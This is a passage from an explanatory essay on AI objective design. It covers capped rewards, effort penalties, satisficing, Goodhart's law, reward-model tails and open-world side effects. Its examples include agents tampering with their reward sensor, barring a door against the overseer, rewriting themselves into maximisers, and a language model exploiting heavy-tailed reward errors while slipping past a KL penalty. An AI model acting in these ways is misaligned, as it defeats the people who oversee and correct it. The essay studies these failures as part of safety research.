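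Making 15 widgets is ordinary, but a variance close to zero is unusual, and Armstrong thinks achieving it could require excess capacity, control of the supply chain and the removal of people who might get in the way. Any reward that peaks at 15 and falls away on both sides will tend to penalise spread near the peak, even if it doesn't use a square.

Still, most of the improvement may come from modest measures. If a small stock of spare widgets cut the standard deviation to 0.5, the expected reward would rise from −4 to −0.25. Taking control of the suppliers would add only another 0.24. A wider target leaves even less to gain. Suppose the agent scores 1 for any number from 10 to 20 and 0 otherwise, and output follows a bell curve centred on 15. The factory with a standard deviation of 2 succeeds about 98.8% of the time. Like the broom, the agent can still gain a little by reducing the remaining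 1.2% chance of failure, and it has no reason not to.

### Charging for effort

If the trouble is that nothing counts against further precautions, designers could subtract a penalty for effort. Suppose filling the cauldron takes 20 buckets, and flooding the workshop takes another 500 and raises the chance that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.9999%. With a penalty of 0.05 points a bucket, filling the cauldron would lose the broom a full point, so it would do nothing. With a penalty below about 0.000002 points a bucket, it would flood the workshop. Any penalty between these would make the broom fill the cauldron without flooding the workshop. The upper limit is 25,000 times the lower, so a designer who knew all the broom's options would not need to set the penalty precisely.

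The problem is harder if the broom has an option that nobody considered. Suppose it can open a sluice gate and let in the river, which would flood the workshop and fill the cauldron. If opening the gate takes only as much effort as carrying one bucket, it is both the surest plan and the easiest. Raising the penalty on effort only increases the gate's advantage over carrying 20 buckets, until the penalty is so high that the broom does nothing. Effort is a proxy for harm, so penalising it restrains the broom only where harmful actions are also laborious. Arbital gives a more worrying case, in which the least laborious way for a capable AI to finish a job is to build a second AI that optimises without restraint. Designers can instead penalise changes to the world, using impact penalties, which a later section covers.

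A cap on the reward can make existing deterrents to tampering more effective. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers a paperclip-making agent that can tamper with the sensor that determines its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain that an agent might do this because it may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, which no observation can refute. Without a cap, a false reading could justify almost any effort. Suppose the reward can't exceed 5,000 a day, honest work earns 4,500, and tampering takes two days during which the agent earns nothing. Tampering then gives the agent more total reward only if it plans more than 20 days ahead. But if honest work earns only 3,000, tampering gives more after five days. The cap therefore has to stay close to what honest work can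 earn, and the 2021 paper suggests giving people a way to update it.

A goal can also discourage extreme action by penalising delay. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Until the milk is delivered, hoarding resources or improving its own intellect would only delay it. Afterwards, the agent may still doubt that it brought the right carton, and it has no other goal to pursue. A fixed deadline solves this because nothing the agent does after the deadline can change its score, but it does not restrain the agent before then.

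### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Another fix is to stop maximising. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) recounts that the economist Herbert Simon used the word **satisficing** for behaviour that aims to meet a level of aspiration instead of reaching an optimum. People satisfice when they rent the first flat they find that meets their needs.

The word "satisficer" has caused some confusion in AI, because an agent that maximises a capped score can look like one. The broom maximises a capped score, and it never stops looking for improvements. A satisficer in the stricter sense accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is nine paperclips and the agent can take a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion paperclips. The gamble's expected yield is ten paperclips, so the satisficer may accept it. An agent that maximises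 paperclips up to a cap of nine would value it at nine billionths of a paperclip and look for something better.

A satisficing broom with a threshold of 95% doesn't need to flood the workshop, because filling the cauldron once meets the threshold. But flooding the workshop also meets it, so the rule permits that too. Arbital uses the example of an AI told to paint one car pink to show that a threshold allows mild plans without ruling out extreme ones. The satisficer's behaviour depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the threshold doesn't specify.

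*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that satisficers that choose at random among acceptable outcomes still tend towards choices that keep more outcomes available. Suppose turning left leads to one outcome, turning right leads to any of three, and exactly two of the four are good enough. If the left-hand outcome is not good enough, the agent always turns right. If it is, the agent turns right half the time. So whichever two outcomes are good enough, left is never the likelier choice. The result matters here because money and power also keep more outcomes available. But it is a count over different ways of assigning which outcomes are good enough, and a designer's chosen goal may be an exception.

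A simple alternative is for the agent to stick with what already works. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies an agent that explores rarely tried actions until it finds one that meets its target, then keeps using that action. That would suit a broom whose usual method is harmless, though the exploration beforehand might cause harm.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program may meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser's expected score is at least as high. This may be easier than following the original plan if that plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed rules against this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

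Commenters on the post objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. One of them, BruceyB, replied with a case where a satisficer does have a reason. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and is about to play a game that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would choose the ten and expect exactly nine, so she rewrites herself as one. She could also have met the target by committing to a whole strategy in advance. The example shows that some satisficers have a reason to become maximisers, which is much less than Armstrong's conclusion requires.

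Even so, a designer who relies on satisficing needs the agent to keep following that rule. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* hypothesizes that programmers must write the decision rule directly into the agent rather than let it emerge from training. This would exclude the usual way of building advanced AI, in which training shapes most of how a system makes decisions. A later section covers quantilizers, a more careful attempt at mildness, which choose at random from the better plans in a range of ordinary ones.

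### When drastic action lowers the odds

These arguments all depend on drastic action making success more certain, but it may make success less certain. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. An agent that tries to seize control of its surroundings also gives people a reason to stop it.

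Suppose the broom could bar the workshop door against anyone who might empty the cauldron. If that worked, the chance of the cauldron being full would rise from 99.9% to 99.9999%. If it failed, the sorcerer would destroy the broom and leave the cauldron empty. Barring the door is then worthwhile only if it works more than about 99.9% of the time, and that threshold would be even higher if leaving it unbarred were more reliable.

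The result is similar for the widget factory. If a failed attempt to control the suppliers closed the factory, it would make no widgets and score −225. The attempt outperforms the ordinary factory, which scores −4, if it succeeds more than about 98.2% of the time. To outperform the factory that keeps spare stock, it has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Gallow also tested the preference for certainty more generally, by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. Under his assumptions, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely the agent is to choose it. The value of an act with many possible results is an average over good and bad ones, so the act is less likely to rank best (or worst). The bias can be slight. In one illustration with three acts, their chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of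 people, since such a plan may depend on how they respond, which is hard to predict.

The risk of failure is a good reason to doubt that a system with a limited goal would try to take over the world, but it is weaker protection against a very capable system because the risk falls as the system's abilities grow. A system that overestimates its abilities may try anyway. Many precautions, such as buying spare parts or checking the cauldron again, also provoke no resistance until the system has taken them very far.

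## When maximising an imperfect objective does harm

People can end up better off even when an optimiser drives something they value to its minimum, as Theorem 1 predicts it will. The recommender described earlier ended with no diversity, no community well-being and a true utility of 14.1, which was a loss only because the site had started at 18. If the site had started with 2 of everything, its true utility would have been 8, and the same optimisation would have raised it to 14.1. To show that an incomplete objective does harm, one has to compare what people lose on the omitted attributes with what they gain on the others.

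### Theorem 2 and its low floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions under which the losses must outweigh the gains, whichever attributes the designers leave out. Their answer, Theorem 2, requires that for every level of true utility *u*, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least *u* is **compact**. A compact set includes its own edges and does not extend forever in any direction. This means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either run out of resources or make things worse than *u*. The condition ignores the attributes' floors, so the possible directions include lowering an attribute without end.

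Suppose the condition holds. Then for any proxy that omits something, and for any *u*, however low, optimisation eventually takes true utility to *u* or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1:

1. Among the affordable states worth at least *u*, find the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
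2. From that state, lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned one. If the floor is low enough to permit this, the proxy score rises.
3. The robot can therefore reach a score that no affordable state worth at least *u* can match.
4. As the robot approaches its highest possible score, it passes that point. Every state it visits from then on is worth less than *u*.

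Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot could maximise while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

An example from Neth shows the role of the floor. People care about two attributes, *x* and *y*, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of about 6.64. The compactness condition holds because neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so a high *x* can't make up for a very low *y*. Neth sets the floor for *y* at 0, and the table also includes other floors.

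| Lowest possible *y* | Where the proxy ends | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| −2 | (4.30, −2) | 2.30 |
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 |

When the floor drops from 0 to −10, the optimiser gains 0.07 on its proxy and people lose almost 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result arbitrarily costly because, for any level of true utility, a low enough floor takes the outcome below it. In any particular world, though, the floors are already fixed, and the damage stops when the attributes reach them. The theorem is about a series of worlds with lower and lower floors, so it does not imply that any one world will get worse without limit.

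Whether the condition holds depends on how the trade-offs change during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that three properties together are enough. First, each attribute's sensitivity, the true utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up, must fall towards zero as the attribute grows. Second, true utility and the constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, the rate at which the constraint changes with each attribute must stay above some fixed positive value. Exchanges that help at first will then eventually reduce true utility. Neth's example lacks the third property, because 2ʸ hardly changes once *y* is far below zero, but it still satisfies the compactness condition.

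Neth also gives a case where the condition fails. Resources limit *x* + *y* to 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Each unit moved from *x* to *y* raises true utility by 1, no matter how many units have already moved. If *x* could fall to −100, *y* would reach 105 and true utility would be 110. The optimiser sacrifices *x* completely, as Theorem 1 predicts, but this makes people better off.

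### Worse than what?

Neth's main complaint is that Theorem 2 does not settle whether optimisation leaves people worse off than they were. With the floor at 0, optimising the proxy leads to (4.25, 0). People who started at (3, 3), worth 6, end up worse off, while people who started at (2, 2), worth 4, end up slightly better off. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

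The condition also excludes every true utility that has a lowest possible value. Suppose that value is 0, and take *u* to be 0. Every state then has a utility of at least *u*, so the set in the theorem contains every state that the resources allow. Lowering an attribute only frees resources, so this set includes states where some attribute is arbitrarily low. The set is therefore unbounded, so it is not compact.

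That exclusion can seem arbitrary. In Neth's example, one can replace the true utility *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states as before. The state (3, 3) is now worth 0.998 and (4.25, 0) is worth 0.986. The optimiser behaves as it did, and people who started at (3, 3) still regret it, but Theorem 2 no longer applies. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer bounded utilities, because unbounded ones cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty.

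This objection weakens the usual reading of the theorem more than the theorem itself. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, losses cannot be arbitrarily large, so a theorem about arbitrarily large losses should not apply. But most designers need to know whether a system will leave people worse off than before, which requires a different condition.

Neth proposes two conditions. **Minimal Balance** holds when every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. The proxy's best state cannot then be the best state for people, because by Theorem 1 it has all the unmentioned attributes at their floors. **Actual Balance** holds when some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse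 off than they were at the start. Minimal Balance holds throughout Neth's example. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), because the best feasible state with *y* at 0 is worth 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3) but more than that of (2, 2).

Both conditions are less demanding assumptions about people's values than compactness. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank against the starting point, so people who doubt that value can be quantified can still accept them. To make Minimal Balance plausible, Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, some of whom have no representative. A good settlement would hardly leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing.

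Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since the condition is that losing the attribute entirely would be worse than the present. But people can often check it without writing down their true objective, by asking whether the objective being maximised omits anything so important that no gain elsewhere would make up for losing all of it. The delivery van's objective clearly does, because no saving of time would make up for losing all pedestrian safety. Under Actual Balance, the harm may begin immediately or only after a long period of improvement.

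Even a harmful proxy might be the best option available if discovering and pursuing the true objective would take too many resources. Neth defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the true utility of the best state minus that of the state reached by maximising the proxy. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, so maximising the true objective is better than maximising the proxy only if the extra research and measurement would use up less than 2.4 units of utility. The *actual proxy loss* compares the proxy's result with the starting state instead, and is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Someone who starts at (2, 2) and lacks the resources to investigate further would therefore gain by optimising the proxy.

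### Objectives that leave nothing out

A designer who tries to list every attribute may miss some, and Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that even a nearly complete objective could fail almost completely. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.

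Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values but no desire to avoid repeating itself might find the best experience and replay it until the end of time. He thought that more than one omission would be this damaging, though not every one. He later compared the problem to dialling a phone number, since someone who gets nine of the ten digits right does not reach a person who is 90% similar.

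The essay anticipated the complaint that this view is parochial, and that a galaxy full of creatures with quite different goals might be fine. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a strange and even incomprehensible civilisation, but he expected any future that did not descend from human values to be dull and pointless.

How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. Suppose people care about ten attributes, none of which can be negative, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. An optimiser maximises the sum of nine of them and leaves the tenth at zero. If true utility is the sum of all ten, the outcome is worth 30 out of a possible 31.6, a loss of about 5%. If true utility is their product, the outcome is worth nothing. Boredom is a persuasive example of fragility because variety seems to multiply the value of other things more than it adds to them, but this doesn't show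 that most human values work that way.

The kind of mistake in the objective also matters. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once fully defined. Let *U* be a complete statement of what people value, and let *W* be an unrelated objective that always lies between 0 and 1. A system that maximises *U* + *W* will never choose a state that is more than 1 unit worse by *U* than the best one, because the gain in *W* could not make up for the loss in *U*. If 1 unit is a trivial loss, adding *W* is harmless. One reply to the post added that people may get plenty of something that nobody is maximising, as they do now with carbon dioxide.

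The guarantee for *U* + *W* requires the mistake to be small in every state. Designers cannot inspect every state, so they check a sample to see whether the objective usually agrees with their judgement. Cross and colleagues studied how far designers can rely on such agreement.

In one of their examples, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People would most like both trains to go straight on. A turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn they crash. The agent's objective matches people's values exactly in three of the four possible states, but it gives the crash the highest score. The table shows what happens when all four states start equally likely and the agent shifts probability towards those it scores highly. The values and the rule for shifting probability come from Cross and colleagues. Under that rule, each state's probability is proportional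 to e^(*k* × score), where *k* represents optimisation pressure.

| State | Value to people | Agent's score | Chance at *k* = 0 | Chance at *k* = 10 | Chance at *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |

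Agreement in 75% of states is a poor standard, but raising the percentage does not help much. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 states, so a test that required 99.9% agreement would still permit one mistake, and a single mistake about the crash is enough to lead to it. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, only an objective that is right in every state is certain to avoid the worst outcome. The requirement is looser when people regard many states as perfect. If they regarded 100 of the 1,024 that way, an objective that led to the worst outcome would have to misjudge all 100 as well as the crash, so it would fail a test that required 95% agreement.

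In a world that varies continuously, no such test is strict enough. Cross and colleagues represent the states as points in a box and suppose that designers have made large disagreements between the two objectives as rare as they like, short of impossible. Someone could still build an objective that passes the test and leads to the worst outcome. Roughly, they would take people's true objective and add a thin spike at the state people like least, just high enough to give that state the highest score. A strong optimiser looks for the highest score, so it would choose that state, but a test of random states can easily miss it. If the states lie along a line and the spike covers one ten-thousandth of it, a test of a thousand random states will miss the spike about nine times in ten. In a box with ten dimensions, a spike that covers a tenth of each dimension takes up only one ten-billionth of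 the whole, so a random test would almost never land on it.

An objective can also fail without a spike. The restaurant agent described earlier values both meals and satisfaction, but may sacrifice satisfaction completely. For example, let *m* be meals and *s* be satisfaction, both non-negative, with *m*² + *s*² at most 100. If the agent maximises *m* + *s*³/1000, more satisfaction always raises the score when the number of meals is fixed. But starting from 10 meals and no satisfaction, the first bit of satisfaction adds less to the score than the meals it displaces, so the agent stays at (10, 0). If the agent maximised *m* + *s*/10 instead, satisfaction would have a steady weight and the agent would end with about 1 unit of it.

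Such an agent at least wastes nothing, so the outcome can be no worse than the worst state where no attribute can rise without another falling. If people value the restaurant at *m* + *s*, the worst such state is worth 10 and the best is worth 14.1, while a restaurant with no meals and no satisfaction would be worth 0. More generally, Cross and colleagues assume that people always prefer more of each attribute when the others stay the same. Under that assumption, a fully listed objective can produce the worst feasible state only if the feasible region contains a state from which every possible change raises some attribute and lowers another. Cross and colleagues call this possible but not very natural.

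### High scores that come from error

The thin spike is one large mistake in an otherwise accurate objective. An objective may also be slightly wrong about nearly everything, and then the harm depends on how common the larger errors are. Researchers study this problem as a form of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

If each option's proxy score is its true value plus an error, an option can score highly because its true value is high or because its error is large. An optimiser that uses only the score cannot distinguish these cases. Which is more likely depends on the **tails** of the distributions of true value and error, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values shrinks. It shrinks at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. The errors of a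 kitchen scale are usually light-tailed. Storm damage is heavy-tailed, since a single hurricane can do more damage than decades of ordinary bad weather.

The next table uses invented numbers. True value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the light-tailed case, the error follows the same curve. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that the error exceeds *z* is 1/*z*³ for any *z* above 1.

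| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

With light-tailed errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value near 5 and an error near 5, because two fairly unusual values are more likely than one extremely unusual value. With heavy-tailed errors, one enormous error is by far the most likely explanation. The score then carries almost no information about the true value, and stricter selection loses the gains from milder selection.

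*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true value, the average true value returns to its level without selection as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. In this paper, "catastrophic" means that optimisation ends up achieving nothing, whereas Cross and colleagues use the word for the worst possible outcome.

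Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a safeguard for chatbots. When developers train a language model on a reward estimated from human ratings, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. It is meant to keep the model too close to the original to exploit errors in the reward.

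A model can exploit heavy-tailed reward errors while hardly drifting from the original model. Suppose the original produces outputs with a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new model behaves the same way, except that 1% of the time it picks an output with a reward above 1,000. This adds at least 10 to its average reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead picks an output with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains at least as much for a divergence of about 0.0003. The model's usefulness is practically unchanged, because it behaves as before nearly all the time. If the tail were exponential, with probability e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, and the KL penalty would work. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find these policies.

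They also checked the tails of two reward models then in use. In most of their tests the rewards looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for outputs with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. A model that used the best of these outputs 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in reward. This is fairly good evidence that heavy tails were not a problem for those reward models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible outputs and other reward models may differ.

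Heavy-tailed errors can also make the proxy misleading among the highest-scoring options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied options whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law. Under a power law, the larger the threshold an error has passed, the further past it the error is likely to be. Suppose an option needs a score of 10 to qualify. An option with a true value of 1 then needs an error of at least 9, and one with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. Under one of the power laws they plotted, their expected scores if they qualify are 16 and 16.7 respectively, so the worse option tends to score higher.

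Selecting on a proxy can do harm even when the proxy correlates strongly with true value. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimated that selection can become counterproductive when it keeps a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, this can happen when the optimiser keeps less than the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The estimate is rough, and it is too pessimistic when true values also have a heavy tail. In one such case, the estimated threshold was the top 1 in 256, but selection began to do harm only at around the top 1 in 4 million.

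El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. But the algorithm with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while another candidate had a true score of 56,539. The simulation shows how a mistaken assumption about users can produce very large errors, but it is too simple to show how often this happens on real platforms.

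In the cases so far, the size of the errors was unrelated to true value. If worse options tend to have larger errors, selection can produce a much worse outcome than no selection at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have slightly heavier tails for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. Like Theorem 2, this result requires that outcomes can get indefinitely worse.

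Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either if they depend on an option's true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only options of middling quality have errors, so the highest scores go to middling options even though the errors are light-tailed. The reward models they checked looked light-tailed, but other researchers had measured true performance falling under heavy optimisation, as a later section describes. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the fall.

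Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked more closely at cases where true value and error are dependent. When both follow bell curves and true value varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising true value, even if the two are linked. The proxy becomes less informative among the top candidates, but a higher score still goes with higher true value on average. They then built a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with low true values. In that example, stricter selection pushes the average true value towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a selection threshold of 10, the average true value is about 1/100 in one version of the example and about 1/10,000 in another with a lighter tail. A designer therefore can't judge how dangerous a proxy is from the weight of the error's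 tail alone.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system. The error can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves open, so they regard the harmful case, a heavy tail, as a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. They are right that the tail can't be known in advance, but that doesn't show that it is heavy. Developers can also examine the tail of the reward without knowing the true goal, as Kwa and colleagues did. This gives them some evidence about the error, but none about whether it depends on true value.

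### How likely harm is, and when errors help

The spike, the crash and the sacrificed diners show that a bad objective can pass a reasonable test. To estimate how often this would happen, we would need a probability for each objective that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest that simpler objectives may be more probable, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions. They expect the most natural objectives to be well behaved if the test is strong. An objective with a spike seems more complicated than the same objective without one. But how simple an objective is depends on the language used to describe it, so we can't calculate probabilities from this argument without further assumptions about training.

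Whether an imperfect objective does harm also depends on how the system searches. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual way of training language models on rewards. This method makes outputs that score above the current average more likely, and their probability rises faster the higher they score and the more often the model already produces them. An output that the model almost never produces therefore has almost no influence on training, even if its reward is badly wrong.

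This is some reassurance about thin spikes, since a model is unlikely to start out producing the outputs under one. But the guarantee that Shang and colleagues prove weakens quickly as training continues. In a simple case with large errors, if the model initially gives the misjudged outputs a total probability below about 1 in 2 million, its probabilities after one unit of training time stay within 1% of what accurate rewards would have produced. For the same guarantee after two units, the initial probability must be below about 1 in 50 billion. The errors may have much less effect than these worst-case calculations allow, but a system that trains for longer or searches more widely is more likely to find a spike.

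Shang and colleagues identify another error that is usually harmless. If a bad output has the wrong reward, but that reward is still below the model's average at the start of training, the model will generally not move towards it. For example, confusing a terrible answer with a poor one makes little difference when the model already does better than both.

Some errors in the reward can speed up training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and everything else has −1. The model initially produces the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. Training at first pushes the model about 90 times more strongly towards the mediocre output, because the model produces it so much more often. In experiments with these rewards, Shang and colleagues found that training first concentrated on the mediocre output and then stalled. When they falsely gave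 that output a reward of −1, training went directly to the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two instructions at once. One instruction might be to start the response with a verb. Giving half a point for each instruction sometimes taught the model only the easier one. Giving a point only when the model followed both could teach it both, even though this reward ignored partial success. With some other pairs of instructions, the model learned both quickly from partial credit but failed to learn from the stricter reward.

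These helpful errors do not conflict with the maximisation theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and of Cross and colleagues, because those theorems concern a system that has already found the highest score. In the example with the mediocre output, the best output keeps the highest reward, so the error affects only how quickly training reaches it. The mathematical results of Shang and colleagues also rest on simplifications, including a single prompt and a model much simpler than a neural network.

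If developers could tell harmful errors from harmless ones in advance, they could focus on removing the harmful ones. Shang and colleagues tried this by training four language models with 13 reward models. The standard measure of a reward model's quality counts all ranking mistakes equally. Their revised measure ignores mistakes that should be harmless according to the theory, and it usually better predicted how much the language model would improve. Even so, its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

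## Why an open world makes an objective harder to write

A chess program's objective can be as simple as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Chess is a closed world, in which the rules list every piece, square and legal move, so no move can affect anything outside the game. A robot that carries boxes around a house works in an open world. It might break a window or frighten a guest, and nobody can list in advance everything else it might meet or affect.

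Puzzles are closed worlds only by convention, as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, showed in *Circumscription* (1980). In one old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the missionaries are ever outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals eat them. The standard solution describes each state by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, which allows at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. McCarthy imagined a listener who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the expected solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

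The puzzle doesn't rule out any of this. Solvers assume that the only relevant things are those the puzzle mentions or common sense implies, but McCarthy pointed out that at a real river this would be only a conjecture. Databases rely on a similar **closed-world assumption**. *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework* (2022) defines it as the assumption that the positive information in the database is complete. For example, if a timetable shows no train at noon, travellers conclude that there isn't one.

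The awkward listener found hazards, such as the leak, and opportunities, such as the bridge. An optimiser also searches for opportunities, and in an open world it may find some that its designers never thought to score.

### Effects that nobody listed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example of an unlisted hazard. A robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest route. If the reward falls by 0.01 points a second and a detour adds two seconds, the robot breaks the vase to save 0.02 points.

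A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. They also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people may already have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

Forbidding all irreversible changes would rule out some that a task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking the vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but a robot can cross a room without breaking the vase, whereas making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Whether a change is an unwanted side effect therefore depends on the task. Krakovna and colleagues thought that listing every disruption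 could work for a robot with a narrow range of surroundings, but was unlikely to work as those surroundings became more complex and varied.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, classified unwanted side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car misses a construction worker's hand signal (safety-critical) |
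| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall but can't restore a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles (unavoidable) |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot dirties the rug as it pushes a box, in a room that is mostly rug (common) |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot scratches the wall on 20% of the occasions when it slips |
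| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot can detect the scratch it made |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A car splashes pedestrians and still arrives |

Exclusivity, meaning whether a side effect stops a system from completing its task, strongly influences what designers notice. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. That failure is easy to notice because the car stops making progress. Designers are less likely to notice that a car splashes pedestrians when it speeds through puddles, because it still arrives early. Other side effects appear only when a product is used in new surroundings. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia.

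A side effect can also do harm without damaging anything. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after finishing with it. The tool is intact, but nobody else can use it. A list of breakable objects would not cover this case, because the harm depends on what others were planning to do.

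### More combinations to judge

Even with a complete list of the objects in a house, a designer would still have to judge the combinations of their states. If each of *n* objects can be in one of two states, as a door can be open or shut, together they have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten objects have 1,024. Thirty have about a billion, which would take 34 years to judge at one per second. Three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

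These numbers are not an obstacle in themselves. Chess also has more positions than anyone could inspect, but its objective needs to score only the final result. A house with 300 two-way conditions would be manageable too if each condition mattered separately, since 300 numbers would then be enough. The difficulty comes from interactions. An open gas tap is fine while the burner is lit and dangerous when it is not, so no single number for the tap will do. Scoring every pair of conditions would take another 44,850 numbers, and scoring every group of three about 4.5 million. Most would be zero, but someone has to know which ones are not. (A later section asks how much information a safe objective needs.)

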